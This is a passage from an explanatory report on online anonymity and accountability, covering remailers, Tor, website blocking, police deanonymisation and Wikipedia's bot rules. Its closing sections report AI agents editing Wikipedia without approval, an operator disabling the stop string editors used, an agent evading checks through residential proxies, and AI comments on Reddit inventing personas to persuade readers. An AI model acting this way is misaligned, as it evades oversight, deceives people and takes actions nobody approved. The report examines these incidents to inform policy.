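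| Forged requests that buried victims in copies of the server's help file | Each copy showed the victim which machine the request had come from | The forgeries soon subsided |
| About 80 accounts created with one key | New users had to answer a confirmation message | The person stopped |
| Advertising sent to users | Users could refuse mail that did not name them as a recipient | Users reported at least 90% less of it |

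The most damaging episode began when someone forged newsgroup posts in other people's names, choosing groups where advertisers collected addresses. The victims received floods of advertising and blamed the remailers, some of which shut down. People telephoned the technical contact for MIT's network at home in the middle of the night. Mazières and Kaashoek stopped anonymous posts from carrying an invented sender's address, but the forger then listed victims' addresses in the text of messages. They responded by posting an even larger number of fake addresses to the same groups until the attack died down. They could not establish whether the forger had meant to close the remailers.

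The pseudonym server's operators refused to filter messages by content, partly because they thought filters would encourage abuse. During the forgeries, one of their loudest critics demanded that they block every post containing his e-mail address, which would also have blocked anonymous replies to his own posts. They also never closed an account, because readers can easily ignore a troublemaker who keeps the same name, and a banned user might come back in a form that is harder to ignore. The server attracted considerably less abuse than the Mixmaster remailer. Mazières and Kaashoek credit this partly to the trouble of setting up a pseudonym, and suggest that a lasting name may also be less attractive to a harasser.

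The FBI sent a subpoena after someone allegedly posted child pornography under one of the pseudonyms. Mazières and Kaashoek handed over the reply block, which could help only if the FBI then subpoenaed the relays. They also wanted to help a teenager who sounded very distressed and discussed suicide in a newsgroup, but the same design left them no way to find out who it was.

Several of these measures, such as traffic limits and blocks, would work just as well on an AI agent because they do not depend on who is sending. The check on new accounts is more doubtful. Mazières and Kaashoek thought human effort was the best thing for an open service to require of its users, and proposed making people type out text from an image that software could not read. But an agent can repeat a tedious sign-up as often as its operator likes, and GitHub's checks did not reliably stop Mythos 5.

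### The Pittsburgh bomb threats

Between February and April 2012, the University of Pittsburgh received 52 bomb threats and evacuated buildings 136 times, according to The Pitt News' *Man from Ireland charged in making Pitt bomb threats*. The earliest threats were on bathroom walls, but more than 40 arrived by e-mail from 30 March on. The university spent over $300,000 on its response.

The FBI traced some of the e-mails to a server in New York that belonged to the European Counter Network, an Italian activist group. The server was in a facility shared by two activist internet providers, May First and Riseup. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that was advising May First, the provider responded to a subpoena by telling the FBI that the server ran Mixmaster, but the FBI still seized it on 18 April. Mixmaster's logging was off, so the server held no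 record of who had sent the threats. More threats arrived after the seizure.

The seizure also cut off more than 300 e-mail accounts and between 50 and 80 mailing lists, including one belonging to a Mexican migrant solidarity group. Nobody alleged that any of these users were involved in the threats. About two weeks later, a hidden camera filmed the FBI returning the server, as Boing Boing's *Hidden camera records FBI returning snatched anonymous remailer server* (2012) reported.

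On 24 April, Austrian police copied the disk of another remailer under a court order. Christian Mock, who ran it, immediately replaced its keys. In Softpedia's *FBI Pays Visit to Austrian Remailer in Connection to Bomb Threats*, Mock explains that anyone with the old keys could decrypt messages they had intercepted on the way to his server. Seizing a relay that keeps no logs can therefore still be useful, but only to someone who has already been recording its traffic.

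In August a grand jury indicted Adam Busby, a 64-year-old Scottish nationalist living in Dublin. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Resident of Ireland Charged with Making Email Bomb Threats to Pitt Campus* (2012) lists 35 counts over the e-mails to the university. It credits cooperation from private companies and foreign police but does not mention the seized server. In the University Times' *Scottish nationalist indicted in emailed bomb threats* (2012), the federal prosecutor, David Hickton, says Busby had been a suspect since mid-April, around when the FBI took the server. Hickton attributes the result to search warrants on internet companies in the United States and Europe, help from London's counter-terrorism police, and thousands of hours of analysis, but declines to go into detail for fear of jeopardising future cases.

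It is therefore unclear whether investigators traced the e-mails back through the relays or found Busby some other way. Another route seems at least as likely, since he had a history of hoax threats and had reportedly just been convicted in Dublin of e-mailing false bomb warnings about two transatlantic flights. Busby told a newspaper that he alone had sent the threats, according to Levine (2014), *Accused Pitt bomb threatener reportedly claims responsibility*. No American court ever tried him. An Edinburgh court refused to extradite him because he had multiple sclerosis and dementia and was bedridden, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported.

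So the police could find a suspect even though the relays kept no table, but it took them months and the help of several countries. A programmer whom an agent has insulted on a blog can't expect the same effort as a university under daily bomb threats.

### Whether anyone should keep the table

Anon.penet.fi was an informal version of the identity broker (also known as escrowed identity) that Pfitzmann and Hansen described. Its users had only Helsingius's word on when he would disclose their identities. Outsiders asked for his table of users' real addresses over an alleged theft, a copyright complaint and criticism of a politician. Supporters of such records usually have more serious crimes in mind, but once the table existed, Helsingius could not restrict its use to those. He also could not rule out the table being stolen. Hackers at the DEF CON convention announced in 1994 that his server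 had been "seriously compromised", and South Korea's real-name law later exposed personal data on a far larger scale. A registry linking AI agents to their operators would hold the same kind of table.

Riseup's *FBI seizes server providing anonymous remailer and many other services* argues that criminals hardly need remailers, since they can steal phones or hijack other people's computers, and that ordinary people would lose the most without them. This is convincing for determined criminals, but less so for casual ones. Some people misuse a service because it is easy, and would not go to the trouble of stealing a phone. At nym.alias.net, for example, one extra confirmation message was enough to stop someone who was creating accounts in bulk.

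The strongest case for keeping a record also comes from Finland. In March 1999 someone placed an advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, with his year of birth and a physical description, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment. The advertisement claimed that he wanted an intimate relationship with a boy his age or older. He found out about it when a man e-mailed him offering to meet, according to CRIN's *K.U. v. Finland*. The service provider refused to say who had placed the advertisement.

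The police asked the Helsinki District Court to make the provider identify the person who had advertised the boy to paedophiles. The court refused in 2001 because it found no law that explicitly allowed it to override the provider's duty of confidentiality, according to the Human Rights House Foundation's *Violation of the right to respect for private and family life*. The higher courts let the decision stand. Yet the District Court had earlier ordered Helsingius to identify a user over copyright. In 2008 the European court ruled unanimously that Finland had violated the boy's right to respect for his private life because it had no legal framework to protect him, JURIST's *Europe court finds Finland violated human rights convention* (2008) reported.

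A change in the law could have helped this boy only if the provider had a record to disclose. If the advertiser had used a chain of Mixmaster relays, there might have been no such record. Esther Dyson, who chaired EFF when anon.penet.fi closed, told the Los Angeles Times that accountability ultimately requires a way to get at somebody's identity, but she also asked how to protect people with unpopular opinions. Naessens, De Decker and Demuynck argue in *Accountable Anonymous E-Mail* that unconditional anonymity harms the services themselves, because abuse drives users away and legal liability can force a shutdown. They propose adding a control mechanism to an existing anonymous e-mail system.

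Chaum's 1981 paper already contained a compromise. An organisation could accept applications from clients and send their chosen pseudonyms through a series of mixes, so that it could not tell which pseudonym belonged to which applicant. If one client failed to pay a debt, each mix in turn could reveal the random string it had removed from that client's entry, and together the strings would link that pseudonym to its application without exposing anyone else. A thief who broke into a single machine would learn nothing useful, and nobody could hand over the whole table at once, which is what the Finnish police had first wanted. The arrangement might not have stopped the copyright order, since a court that can compel one administrator may be able to compel several. A victim with a legitimate claim would also be unable to identify the person behind a pseudonym if a single mix refused to cooperate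 or had lost its string.

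## Tor: blocking, abuse and how users have been traced

The delays that made Mixmaster e-mail hard to trace would have made web browsing too slow. Tor, launched in October 2003, kept the layered encryption and dropped the delays. By 2017 it had more than two million daily users, according to *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking* (Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues, 2017). By then many websites were blocking Tor users because of abuse, and police had found ways to identify some of those users.

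### A web page through three relays

Suppose Ana wants to read a page on a web forum. Her Tor software downloads a signed list of relays, most of them run by volunteers, and picks three. Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson (2004), in *Tor*, describe how the software then builds a path through them, called a circuit, one relay at a time:

1. It contacts the first relay, the entry, and the two agree on a secret key.
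2. Through the entry relay, it agrees on a second key with the middle relay. The entry relay passes these messages along but cannot work out the key.
3. Through both of those, it agrees on a third key with the last relay, the exit.
4. It wraps Ana's request in three layers of encryption, one for each key. Each relay removes a layer, and the exit relay opens an ordinary connection to the forum.
5. The page comes back the same way. Each relay adds a layer, and Ana's software removes all three.

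| Party | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's internet provider | That Ana is using Tor, when, and how much data she sends | Which site she visits |
| Entry relay | Ana's address and the middle relay | Which site she visits |
| Middle relay | The entry and exit relays | Ana's address or the site |
| Exit relay | The middle relay, the forum, and the page itself if the forum doesn't use encryption | Ana's address |
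| Forum | The exit relay's address and anything Ana types | Ana's address |

If Ana logs in under her own name, the forum knows who she is, and Tor can't help.

The relays delete a circuit's keys once it closes, so someone who seizes a relay afterwards cannot read traffic they recorded earlier. This removes the risk that worried Christian Mock after Austrian police copied his remailer's disk.

Tor can also hide a website's IP address. An onion service is a site that people can reach only through Tor. The visitor and the site each build a circuit to the same relay, so neither learns the other's address.

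### What the designers left exposed

Dingledine and colleagues acknowledged that Tor does not hide the fact that someone is using it or remove identifying details that a browser or other program may give away. It also does not protect against an observer who can watch both ends of a connection.

Such an observer can link Ana to the forum by matching the timing and volume of traffic, without breaking any encryption. If Ana's computer sends a burst of data and the forum receives a similar amount half a second later, that could be a coincidence, but thirty such matches in an evening almost certainly aren't. A mix would blur the pattern by delaying messages, but the designers judged the known defences impractical for live traffic. Tor was already slow. In their test, the front page of cnn.com took about 0.3 seconds to load directly and a median of 2.8 seconds through Tor.

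An attacker can watch both ends of a circuit by running relays and waiting for a user to pick two of them as the first and last. With *m* of the network's *N* relays, the attacker can link at most about (*m*/*N*)² of the traffic. If the network has 1,000 relays, an attacker with 10 could link about one circuit in 10,000, and an attacker with 100 could link about one in 100. The paper warns that an attacker can beat these odds by running relays that attract more than their share of traffic. Tor still uses three relays in 2026, but it now keeps the same entry relay for a long time, because a user who picked a new one every day would eventually pick one run by an attacker.

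### Complaints to the exit relay

The forum's log contains the exit relay's address, so an administrator who traces an attack finds the volunteer who runs that relay. The volunteer did not send the attack and cannot tell who did. Dingledine and colleagues called such abuse a serious barrier to Tor's growth. Tor lets each volunteer set an exit policy, which lists the destinations and types of traffic the relay will accept, and many volunteers refuse to run exits at all. In May 2004 the network had 32 relays and no abuse complaints, which the designers attributed partly to restrictive policies and partly to Tor's low profile.

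Singh and colleagues later collected about three million complaints that exit operators had received by e-mail since 2010. Nearly all of them came from copyright enforcers objecting to file sharing, and one address had sent more than a million. The researchers sorted the remaining 8,370:

| Subject of complaint | Share |
|---|---|
| Network abuse, such as floods of traffic | 38% |
| Attempts to break into accounts or systems | 26% |
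| Automated scanning | 14% |
| Spam | 9% |
| Harassment | 1% |
| Other or unreadable | 11% |

The 1% figure probably understates how common harassment is, because a company's security software can send complaints automatically, whereas a person who receives a threat may not know what an exit relay is or where to complain.

Singh and colleagues also ran ten exit relays, which carried about 3,050 users at a time and drew 5.55 complaints a day. That is 182 a day per 100,000 users, the highest rate among the operators they compared. One large exit received fewer than one per 100,000. They considered the amount of abuse insignificant compared with the number of users, but noted that a single complaint can cover thousands of login attempts.

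### One address for a thousand people

Websites often screen visitors by IP address. An address that has sent spam gets a bad reputation, and the site blocks it or makes its users solve a puzzle. This works fairly well when an address belongs to one household. But everyone who leaves Tor through the same exit relay shares its address and therefore its reputation.

Suppose 1,000 people visit the forum through one exit relay in a day, and two of them use automated tools to try to guess other members' passwords.

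| | Ordinary visitors | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 998 | 2 |
| Requests per person | 10 | 5,000 |
| Total requests | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The attackers are 0.2% of the people but send just over half the requests. The forum can count only requests, so about half the traffic from the address looks hostile. Blocking the address is reasonable on that evidence, but it shuts out 499 ordinary visitors for every attacker. If all 1,000 people had used their home addresses, the forum could have blocked two addresses without shutting out anyone else.

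The block hardly deters the attackers either. They can build a new circuit through another exit relay in seconds and carry on until the site blocks that address too. Ordinary visitors could do the same, but many will give up when the page doesn't load. Nearly all the harm falls on people other than the attackers, who keep whatever they gain.

The same arithmetic may explain why security companies and Tor's defenders disagree sharply about how much Tor traffic is malicious. Singh and colleagues list several estimates. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for other sites, estimated that 94% of requests from Tor were malicious. Mike Perry, writing for the Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains Tor, questioned whether Cloudflare had counted all traffic from an exit as malicious if that exit had ever sent anything malicious. Another company, Imperva, attributed 49% of attack requests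 to Tor, but only about 7% of attack sessions after excluding well-known attack programs that sites can recognise without looking at the address. Akamai found that a request from Tor was 30 times more likely to be an attack than one from elsewhere, but that Tor users were just as likely as other visitors to buy something.

An AI agent could make the imbalance worse, because one operator can generate as many requests as thousands of people. But heavy traffic is easier to notice. Most of the complaints that were not about copyright concerned high-volume abuse, and Singh and colleagues suggest that Tor or the websites could slow such traffic without identifying anyone. Slowing traffic would not help against abuse that needs very little of it, such as a single defamatory post.

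### How many websites turn Tor users away

In *Do You See What I See?*, Khattak, Fifield and colleagues (2016) tried to connect to nearly every IPv4 address, both through Tor exits and from ordinary machines. At least 1.3 million addresses that accepted the ordinary connection refused the one from Tor. Over five days in August 2015, they also requested the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites through about 900 exits. On average, 3.67% of the sites returned an error or a block page to Tor but not to the ordinary machine.

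No site blocked every exit, and more than 700 blocked none. About 16 blocked over 60% of the exits. Some sites seemed to use a list of Tor relays, while others seemed to react to abuse from particular addresses. For example, two sites that used Cloudflare did not block any exit less than about 30 days old, presumably because newer exits had not yet developed a bad reputation. The 42 exits that no site blocked were mostly slow and often switched off.

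Singh and colleagues found a much higher rate. About 20% of their attempts to load the front pages of the top 500 sites through Tor met a block or an extra hurdle. Most of the difference seems to come from the method. Khattak and colleagues used a simple program to check the status code each site returned, but a site can return the code for "OK" with an "access denied" page. Singh and colleagues used a full browser and compared screenshots. When they ran both methods on the same day through the same exits, the status-code method missed many cases.

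Their browser also tried to use the sites:

| Sites tested | Front page only | After using a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 243 sites with a search box | 17.4% | 21.3% after a search |
| 62 sites with a login | 17.1% | 24.6% after logging in |

Some sites, including Wikipedia, let Tor users read but stop them from doing anything that could cause trouble. This seems fairer than a complete block, though it most hurts dissidents and whistleblowers who want to publish.

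When sites share blacklists, abuse on one site can get a Tor exit blocked on others. Singh and colleagues found 88% of Tor exits on at least one commercial blacklist, compared with 0.3% of the addresses at a large university. A university's users also share a network, but its administrators can usually find the student responsible for abuse and deal with them. Of two commercial services that also hide users' addresses, one had about 10% of its addresses on a blacklist and the other had 69%.

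Most lists added Tor relays in response to abuse, but six of the 84 that included Tor added them as a matter of policy. The researchers' new exits appeared on one of those six within three hours, before they could have built up much of a record. Stricter exit policies made no measurable difference, probably because even the strictest ones allow web browsing, and most abuse travels over the web.

These measurements are about ten years old, and the percentages may be quite different in 2026. Cloudflare accounted for most of the block pages in one of Khattak and colleagues' data sets, so a change in its policy alone can change the total substantially. In 2018 Cloudflare began offering its customers' sites through onion services, which let it distinguish between Tor circuits instead of judging all users by the exit relay's address. But networks still treat Tor traffic as a warning sign, and in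 July 2026 a Tor connection alerted the UK AI Security Institute to its agent's behaviour.

### Who visits onion services

Blocking would be easier to justify if most Tor users were using it for illicit purposes. Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020), in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately*, tried to estimate how many are. They collected data from entry relays, where a user's country is visible, and counted the users who connected to onion services. They treated these connections as probably illicit and visits to ordinary websites as probably benign.

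On an average day in an average country, 6.7% of Tor users connected to onion services. The share was 7.8% in countries that the think tank Freedom House rates "free", 6.7% in "partly free" countries and 4.8% in "not free" ones. Jardine and colleagues concluded that Tor's potential harms cluster in free countries. Jardine points out in Inverse's *Peel back the layers* that these countries also host most of the network's infrastructure. Lindner writes in an account of the study, *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, that Iran, Russia and China are among the countries with the most Tor users, and that the great majority of those users visit ordinary websites.

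The Tor Project had already objected to an earlier attempt to measure the use of onion services. Its *Some thoughts on Hidden Services* argues that counting requests reveals more about how different users behave than about how many there are. A program that checks a site every minute makes 1,440 requests a day, while a person may make one. The objection is weaker against the 2020 study, which counted users. The Tor Project's *Some statistics about onions* put onion services at about 3.4% of client traffic, but that is a share of data, not users, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 6.7%.

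A more serious problem is that the study classifies people by the sites they visit, not by what they do there. News organisations run onion services so that readers can get around censorship, and Lindner concedes that some onion sites are harmless and that some ordinary sites are harmful. But *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites a 2013 survey that found child sexual abuse material on 206 of 1,171 onion services, and later work that found these sites were the most visited. Illicit use is clearly a large part of onion service activity, though its exact share is unknown.

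The study also counts as benign nearly everything that exit operators receive complaints about. It puts someone who uses Tor to guess passwords on an ordinary website, or to post lies about a programmer on a blog, in the same category as someone reading banned news. The 6.7% is therefore a poor guide to how much harm Tor users do to ordinary websites. The study does suggest that making Tor less anonymous would harm people in repressive countries more than people elsewhere.

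### How police identified Tor users

*Onion Services in the Wild* (Tippe and Tippe, 2024) examines how Tor users have been identified in practice, whereas much research on the subject looks for technical flaws in the system. In three well-known cases, investigators relied on the weaknesses that Tor's designers had listed in 2004.

In December 2013 someone e-mailed bomb threats to Harvard University during final exams, and the university evacuated four buildings. The sender had used a disposable e-mail service through Tor, so the messages could be traced only to an exit relay. But the sender had used Harvard's wireless network, and according to an FBI affidavit, the university's records showed that one student had connected to Tor in the hours before the threats arrived. Agents interviewed him the same day, and he confessed, saying he had wanted to avoid an exam.

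The records did not prove that he had sent anything, since Tor is legal and a student could have been using it for some other reason. They did give the FBI a very short list of people to talk to, and the proof came from his confession. He would have been much harder to find if he had connected from a café across town.

**Playpen, 2015.** Playpen, an onion service where users shared images of child sexual abuse, had more than 150,000 registered accounts. The FBI located and seized its server in February 2015, but this did not reveal the visitors' IP addresses. The FBI therefore kept the site running for about two weeks and used it to send code to visitors' computers. The code exploited a flaw in their browsers and made each computer report its real IP address directly to the FBI, outside Tor. Internet providers then supplied the subscribers' names. Dingledine and colleagues had warned that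 someone who controls a website might induce a visitor's software to reveal the visitor's identity.

By May 2017 the FBI had counted at least 350 arrests in the United States and 548 abroad. Many defendants challenged the warrant. A magistrate judge in Virginia had issued it for computers across the country and abroad, but the federal rules at the time generally limited magistrates to searches within their own districts. Many trial judges agreed that the warrant broke the rule, and a few threw out the evidence. Appeal courts mostly let prosecutors use the evidence, reasoning that the agents had relied on the warrant in good faith. Since December 2016 the rule has explicitly allowed such warrants when a suspect uses technology to hide a computer's location.

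Defendants also asked to examine the code to check that it had done only what the FBI claimed. In one Washington State case, the government refused to hand over the full code, the judge excluded the evidence, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The FBI also drew criticism for distributing abuse images to thousands of people while it ran the site.

In September 2024 the German public broadcaster NDR reported that German police had identified Tor users by timing their traffic. One of these users helped to run Boystown, a large child abuse forum. He used Ricochet, a chat program that works through onion services. Investigators watched relays over a long period and worked out which entry relay his computer was using. A court then ordered the telecoms company Telefónica to find out which of its customers were connecting to that relay.

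Timing evidence becomes stronger with repetition. Suppose an unrelated connection has a one in ten chance of carrying data at the moment when police send the suspect a message. Out of a million such connections, about 100,000 would match the first message by accident. After six messages, only about one would have matched every time, and after nine, the chance that any had matched every time would be about one in a thousand.

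The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that examined documents from the investigation, concluded that police had used timing attacks successfully several times. The Tor Project replied that the man seemed to have been running an old version of Ricochet that lacked a later protection against such attacks. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Law Enforcement Deanonymizes Tor Users* (2024) was surprised only that the technique had taken so long to become public.

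### Attribution without a back door

Opponents of weakening Tor often argue that police can identify serious criminals without a back door, a deliberate way for the authorities to bypass a system's protection. The three cases partly support this, since investigators did not need Tor's developers to weaken the software or Tor's relays to keep records in any of them.

It is much less clear that police can trace Tor users whenever they need to. Each investigation depended on something the suspect could have avoided, such as a campus network, a vulnerable browser or an outdated chat program. Cases in which police failed rarely make the news, so the famous successes are poor evidence of how often police succeed. Even the Playpen operation led to only about 900 arrests, well under 1% of the site's 150,000 accounts, though many of those accounts were probably inactive or duplicates.

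The effort needed to trace each suspect also varied enormously. At Harvard, investigators searched existing logs and conducted an interview. Playpen required a seized server, a secret browser flaw and years of litigation, but the FBI could spread that effort over hundreds of suspects. The German operation seems to have taken the most effort for each person identified, because it required long surveillance of relays and a search through the connections of one of the country's largest telecoms companies. It also affected bystanders, since every customer who used that entry relay could have come under scrutiny.

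A back door would make each search easier for others as well as for the police who asked for it. Dingledine and colleagues mention that a German court had recently forced a similar service, the Java Anon Proxy, to add a back door. They suggest routing circuits through several countries to make such orders harder to enforce. This also protects users from governments that treat criticism as a crime. Users of anon.penet.fi might have wanted that protection when an Asian government tried to identify one of them.

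Police are unlikely to spend months watching Tor relays over an insult, so most people who use Tor for minor or lawful purposes have little to fear from this kind of investigation. For the same reason, Scott Shambaugh would have been left without help if MJ Rathbun's operator had run the agent through Tor. He could have written to the volunteer who ran the exit relay, but the volunteer would have known only the address of the middle relay.

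## Wikipedia, Reddit and South Korea's real-name law

Few online disputes reach the police. A site's moderators usually handle them, and they often know only an account's name and what it has done. Wikipedia relies on that record and makes nearly all of it public. Reddit also lets people choose any name but makes less of the evidence public. Between 2007 and 2012, South Korea instead required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post.

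### How Wikipedia deals with people it cannot name

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles without giving a name. The site keeps every version of a page, with the time of each change and the account that made it, so a reader can look up almost everything an account has done. Another editor can undo ("revert") a bad edit in seconds, and an administrator (a volunteer with extra powers) can block an account that keeps making them. This works without legal names, but it takes a great deal of unpaid labour. Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia's Volunteers* (2026) gives an idea of the scale.

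A person blocked from Wikipedia can open another account, which Wikipedians call a sockpuppet. In public investigations, editors present evidence that two accounts have the same owner, such as shared turns of phrase or a habit of supporting each other. A few trusted volunteers, known as checkusers, can also compare the accounts' IP addresses and browser details. They sign a confidentiality agreement, the software logs every check, and they normally announce only whether the accounts seem to match. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (Tran, Hill and colleagues, 2019) points out that the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, keeps logged-in users' IP addresses only briefly and never publishes them. If a sockpuppet turns up a year later, investigators therefore have little evidence except its behaviour.

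Wikipedia used to publish an IP address beside each edit made without an account, which gave unregistered editors less privacy than registered ones. English Wikipedia stopped this in November 2025 by introducing temporary accounts. When someone edits without logging in, the software generates a name for them and stores it for up to 90 days in a cookie, a small file in their browser. Everyone can see the name, but only administrators and other experienced volunteers who accept certain conditions can look up the IP address. The change protects people who edit from home, but someone who clears their cookies gets a new name, and ordinary readers can no longer see that the edits came from one address.

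### What Tor users wrote when the block failed

Wikipedia tries to block every Tor exit relay in advance so that Tor users can't edit, but for years it did this badly. Administrators blocked relays by hand, and the software Wikipedia adopted in 2008 missed some, especially those that had gone offline and come back.

Tran and colleagues used these gaps to study the edits the block was keeping out. They compared the addresses and times of edits with historical lists of exit relays and found 11,363 edits made to English Wikipedia through Tor between 2007 and March 2018. Only 562 came after 2013, by which time the software seems to have been working. Over the whole period, administrators and bots issued 45,130 blocks against exit relays. They gave Tor itself as the reason for over three quarters of the blocks and mentioned vandalism in fewer than 2%.

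The researchers compared the Tor edits with edits by other people in the same months. They also judged by hand whether each of about 3,300 edits damaged the article, without knowing who had made it.

| Who made the edit | Reverted, up to 2013 | Reverted, after 2013 | Not damaging, in blind review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor users | 41.1% | 28.2% | 70.1% |
| Unregistered users on ordinary connections | 30.3% | 25.0% | 72.1% |
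| New accounts making their first edit | 35.2% | 30.0% | 64.6% |
| Accounts that had edited before | 5.5% | 5.7% | 92.7% |

In the blind review, Tor users did about as well as other newcomers. In the early years, their edits were reverted more often, largely because of quarrels with other editors. Tor users often reverted other people's work, and only 29% of those reverts survived. Of their other edits, 64% survived, almost the same share as for new accounts. Prejudice may also explain a little of the gap, since some editors who reverted a Tor edit gave the use of a proxy or a ban as their reason.

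Wikipedia's fears had some basis, though. Its rules forbid editors from reverting the same page more than three times in 24 hours. Tran and colleagues found 30 clear violations by Tor users working through a single exit, and 102 possible violations across all exits, many of which looked like one person changing relays to avoid notice. Using a slightly different method, they found only 13 in the three comparison groups combined. Tor made little difference to the quality of the average contribution, but it was very useful for breaking rules that depend on counting an editor's actions.

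Nobody knows whether these editors were typical, since people who got past the block may have been unusually persistent or technically skilled, and some may have been banned users with a grudge. A companion paper, *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019), read the edits more closely and also found that many fitted Wikipedia's norms. Tran and colleagues think that letting Tor users edit may do more good than harm if Wikipedia adds safeguards, such as a way to block misbehaving visitors without identifying them. Their data end in 2018, before an AI agent could write a passable encyclopedia article.

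### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia has had bots since 2002. They do repetitive jobs such as repairing links and removing obvious vandalism. Wikipedia's bot policy sets out what someone must do to run one on the English edition:

1. The operator registers a separate account for the bot, usually with a name ending in "Bot", so that anyone can see that software is making the edits.
2. On the bot's user page, the operator names their own main account and describes what the bot does, when it runs and how fast.
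3. The operator applies for approval, states precisely what the bot will do, and shows that other editors want it done. Applicants should be experienced editors in good standing.
4. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers, usually allows a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
5. If the group approves the task, a senior volunteer gives the account a "bot" flag. This lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the standard list of recent changes. An entirely new task usually needs a new application.
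6. If the bot malfunctions, other editors can often stop it with a button on its user page. The policy recommends such a button but does not insist on one. Administrators can block any bot that breaks the rules, and can block an unapproved one without discussion.

The operator of a Wikipedia bot is responsible for everything it does and has to repair any damage. The operator can use a pseudonym, because Wikipedia asks only for an account in good standing, but risks a reputation that may have taken years to build. The arrangement is clever because people can see that they are dealing with a machine and who is responsible for it, without anyone's legal identity being exposed. It suits the harms that bots usually cause on Wikipedia, which editors can undo, but it would do nothing for someone who lost a job over a false sentence in an article.

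The policy also severely limits unsupervised bots. They generally aren't allowed even to correct spelling, because the right correction depends on context. The rules are designed for programs that repeat one narrow task, but an AI agent might choose its own subjects and write whole articles about them.

### Agents on Wikipedia in 2026

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia pages about AI safety and forecasting and created several articles. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the style as AI-generated and raised the problem on 6 March. The account then admitted that it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude model and OpenClaw, the program that also ran MJ Rathbun. It added a notice to its user page taking responsibility for the accuracy of its work.

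One editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude and makes it stop. The agent stopped posting, and another editor blocked the account. A few days later the blocking editor asked what the account had been for, in case the agent was still running. The agent replied on its talk page and included what it said was its operator's full name. An editor posted the string again, with no effect. That editor searched the agent's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

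The agent then accused the editors of incivility and harassment, and administrators revoked its access to the talk page too. It kept complaining on a blog and on Moltbook. In one post quoted by Gizmodo, it conceded that it had never applied for approval and called the block fair. It said the operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it had picked the articles and made the changes without anyone's approval.

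TomWikiAssist had its own account and eventually a label, but it met none of the bot policy's other requirements. No experienced editor vouched for it, and nobody had tested it. The agent answered complaints about itself, which the policy reserves for the human operator. The editors' improvised stop button worked only until the operator disabled it. Wikipedia can still block a bot's account when its operator ignores the rules, and here that was enough to stop the edits.

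The name the agent disclosed did not make it easier to identify its operator. Wikipedia forbids revealing another user's real identity, and its editors had no way to check whether the name was right. An agent could just as easily name an innocent person. The Wikipedian wrote to the person believed to be the operator but had received no answer when it published its account.

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary household connections. To a checkuser, such an account can look like several unrelated people editing from home. Editors caught both agents fairly easily, but largely because of how the agents wrote. The policy covers "bot-like editing" by any account, automated or not. However, an agent can edit as slowly as a person, and some editors doubted that a rule designed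 for fast, high-volume bots would catch it.

Later that month, English Wikipedia banned the use of AI models to generate or rewrite articles, with exceptions for translating and for copy-editing one's own writing. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the rule, said in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that an agent can run wild 24 hours a day. The rule lets editors remove machine-written text without finding out who posted it, but they still have to recognise the text, which will become harder as models write better.

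In October the Wikimedia Foundation disclosed that it had found unapproved edits on its sites by agents that it believed OpenAI was running. It had investigated after reports of agents misbehaving elsewhere, including on a small German wiki that, according to Fortune (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that almost all of the edits were tests on pages that general readers don't see. Some were potentially malicious attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, adds that the agents made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

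The foundation found no evidence that the agents had stolen its data, but it was worried by how much effort the investigation had taken. It demanded that AI companies at least make their agents easy for website owners to identify. OpenAI could easily have followed the bot policy, because it had a public name and plenty of engineers and didn't need anonymity for protection, as a dissident does. If even OpenAI's agents edited without disclosure, a voluntary rule will probably do little about operators who want to hide.

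### Four months on r/changemyview

Volunteers moderate most of Reddit's thousands of forums, which are called subreddits. In r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) describes how University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than a thousand AI-generated comments there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The accounts were closely supervised compared with later agents, because a researcher reviewed each comment before posting it.

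The model invented people to suit the argument. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, these included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. They could measure this fairly directly because users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. But the figure doesn't show much about how persuasive the arguments would have been on their own, because readers may have deferred to experience the model falsely claimed, such as surviving sexual assault.

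The moderators learned about the experiment from the researchers. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes the researchers' e-mail, which apologised for breaking the forum's rules but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators told their users about the experiment in late April 2025. Reddit said its systems had detected many of the fake accounts, but this had not warned the people arguing with them.

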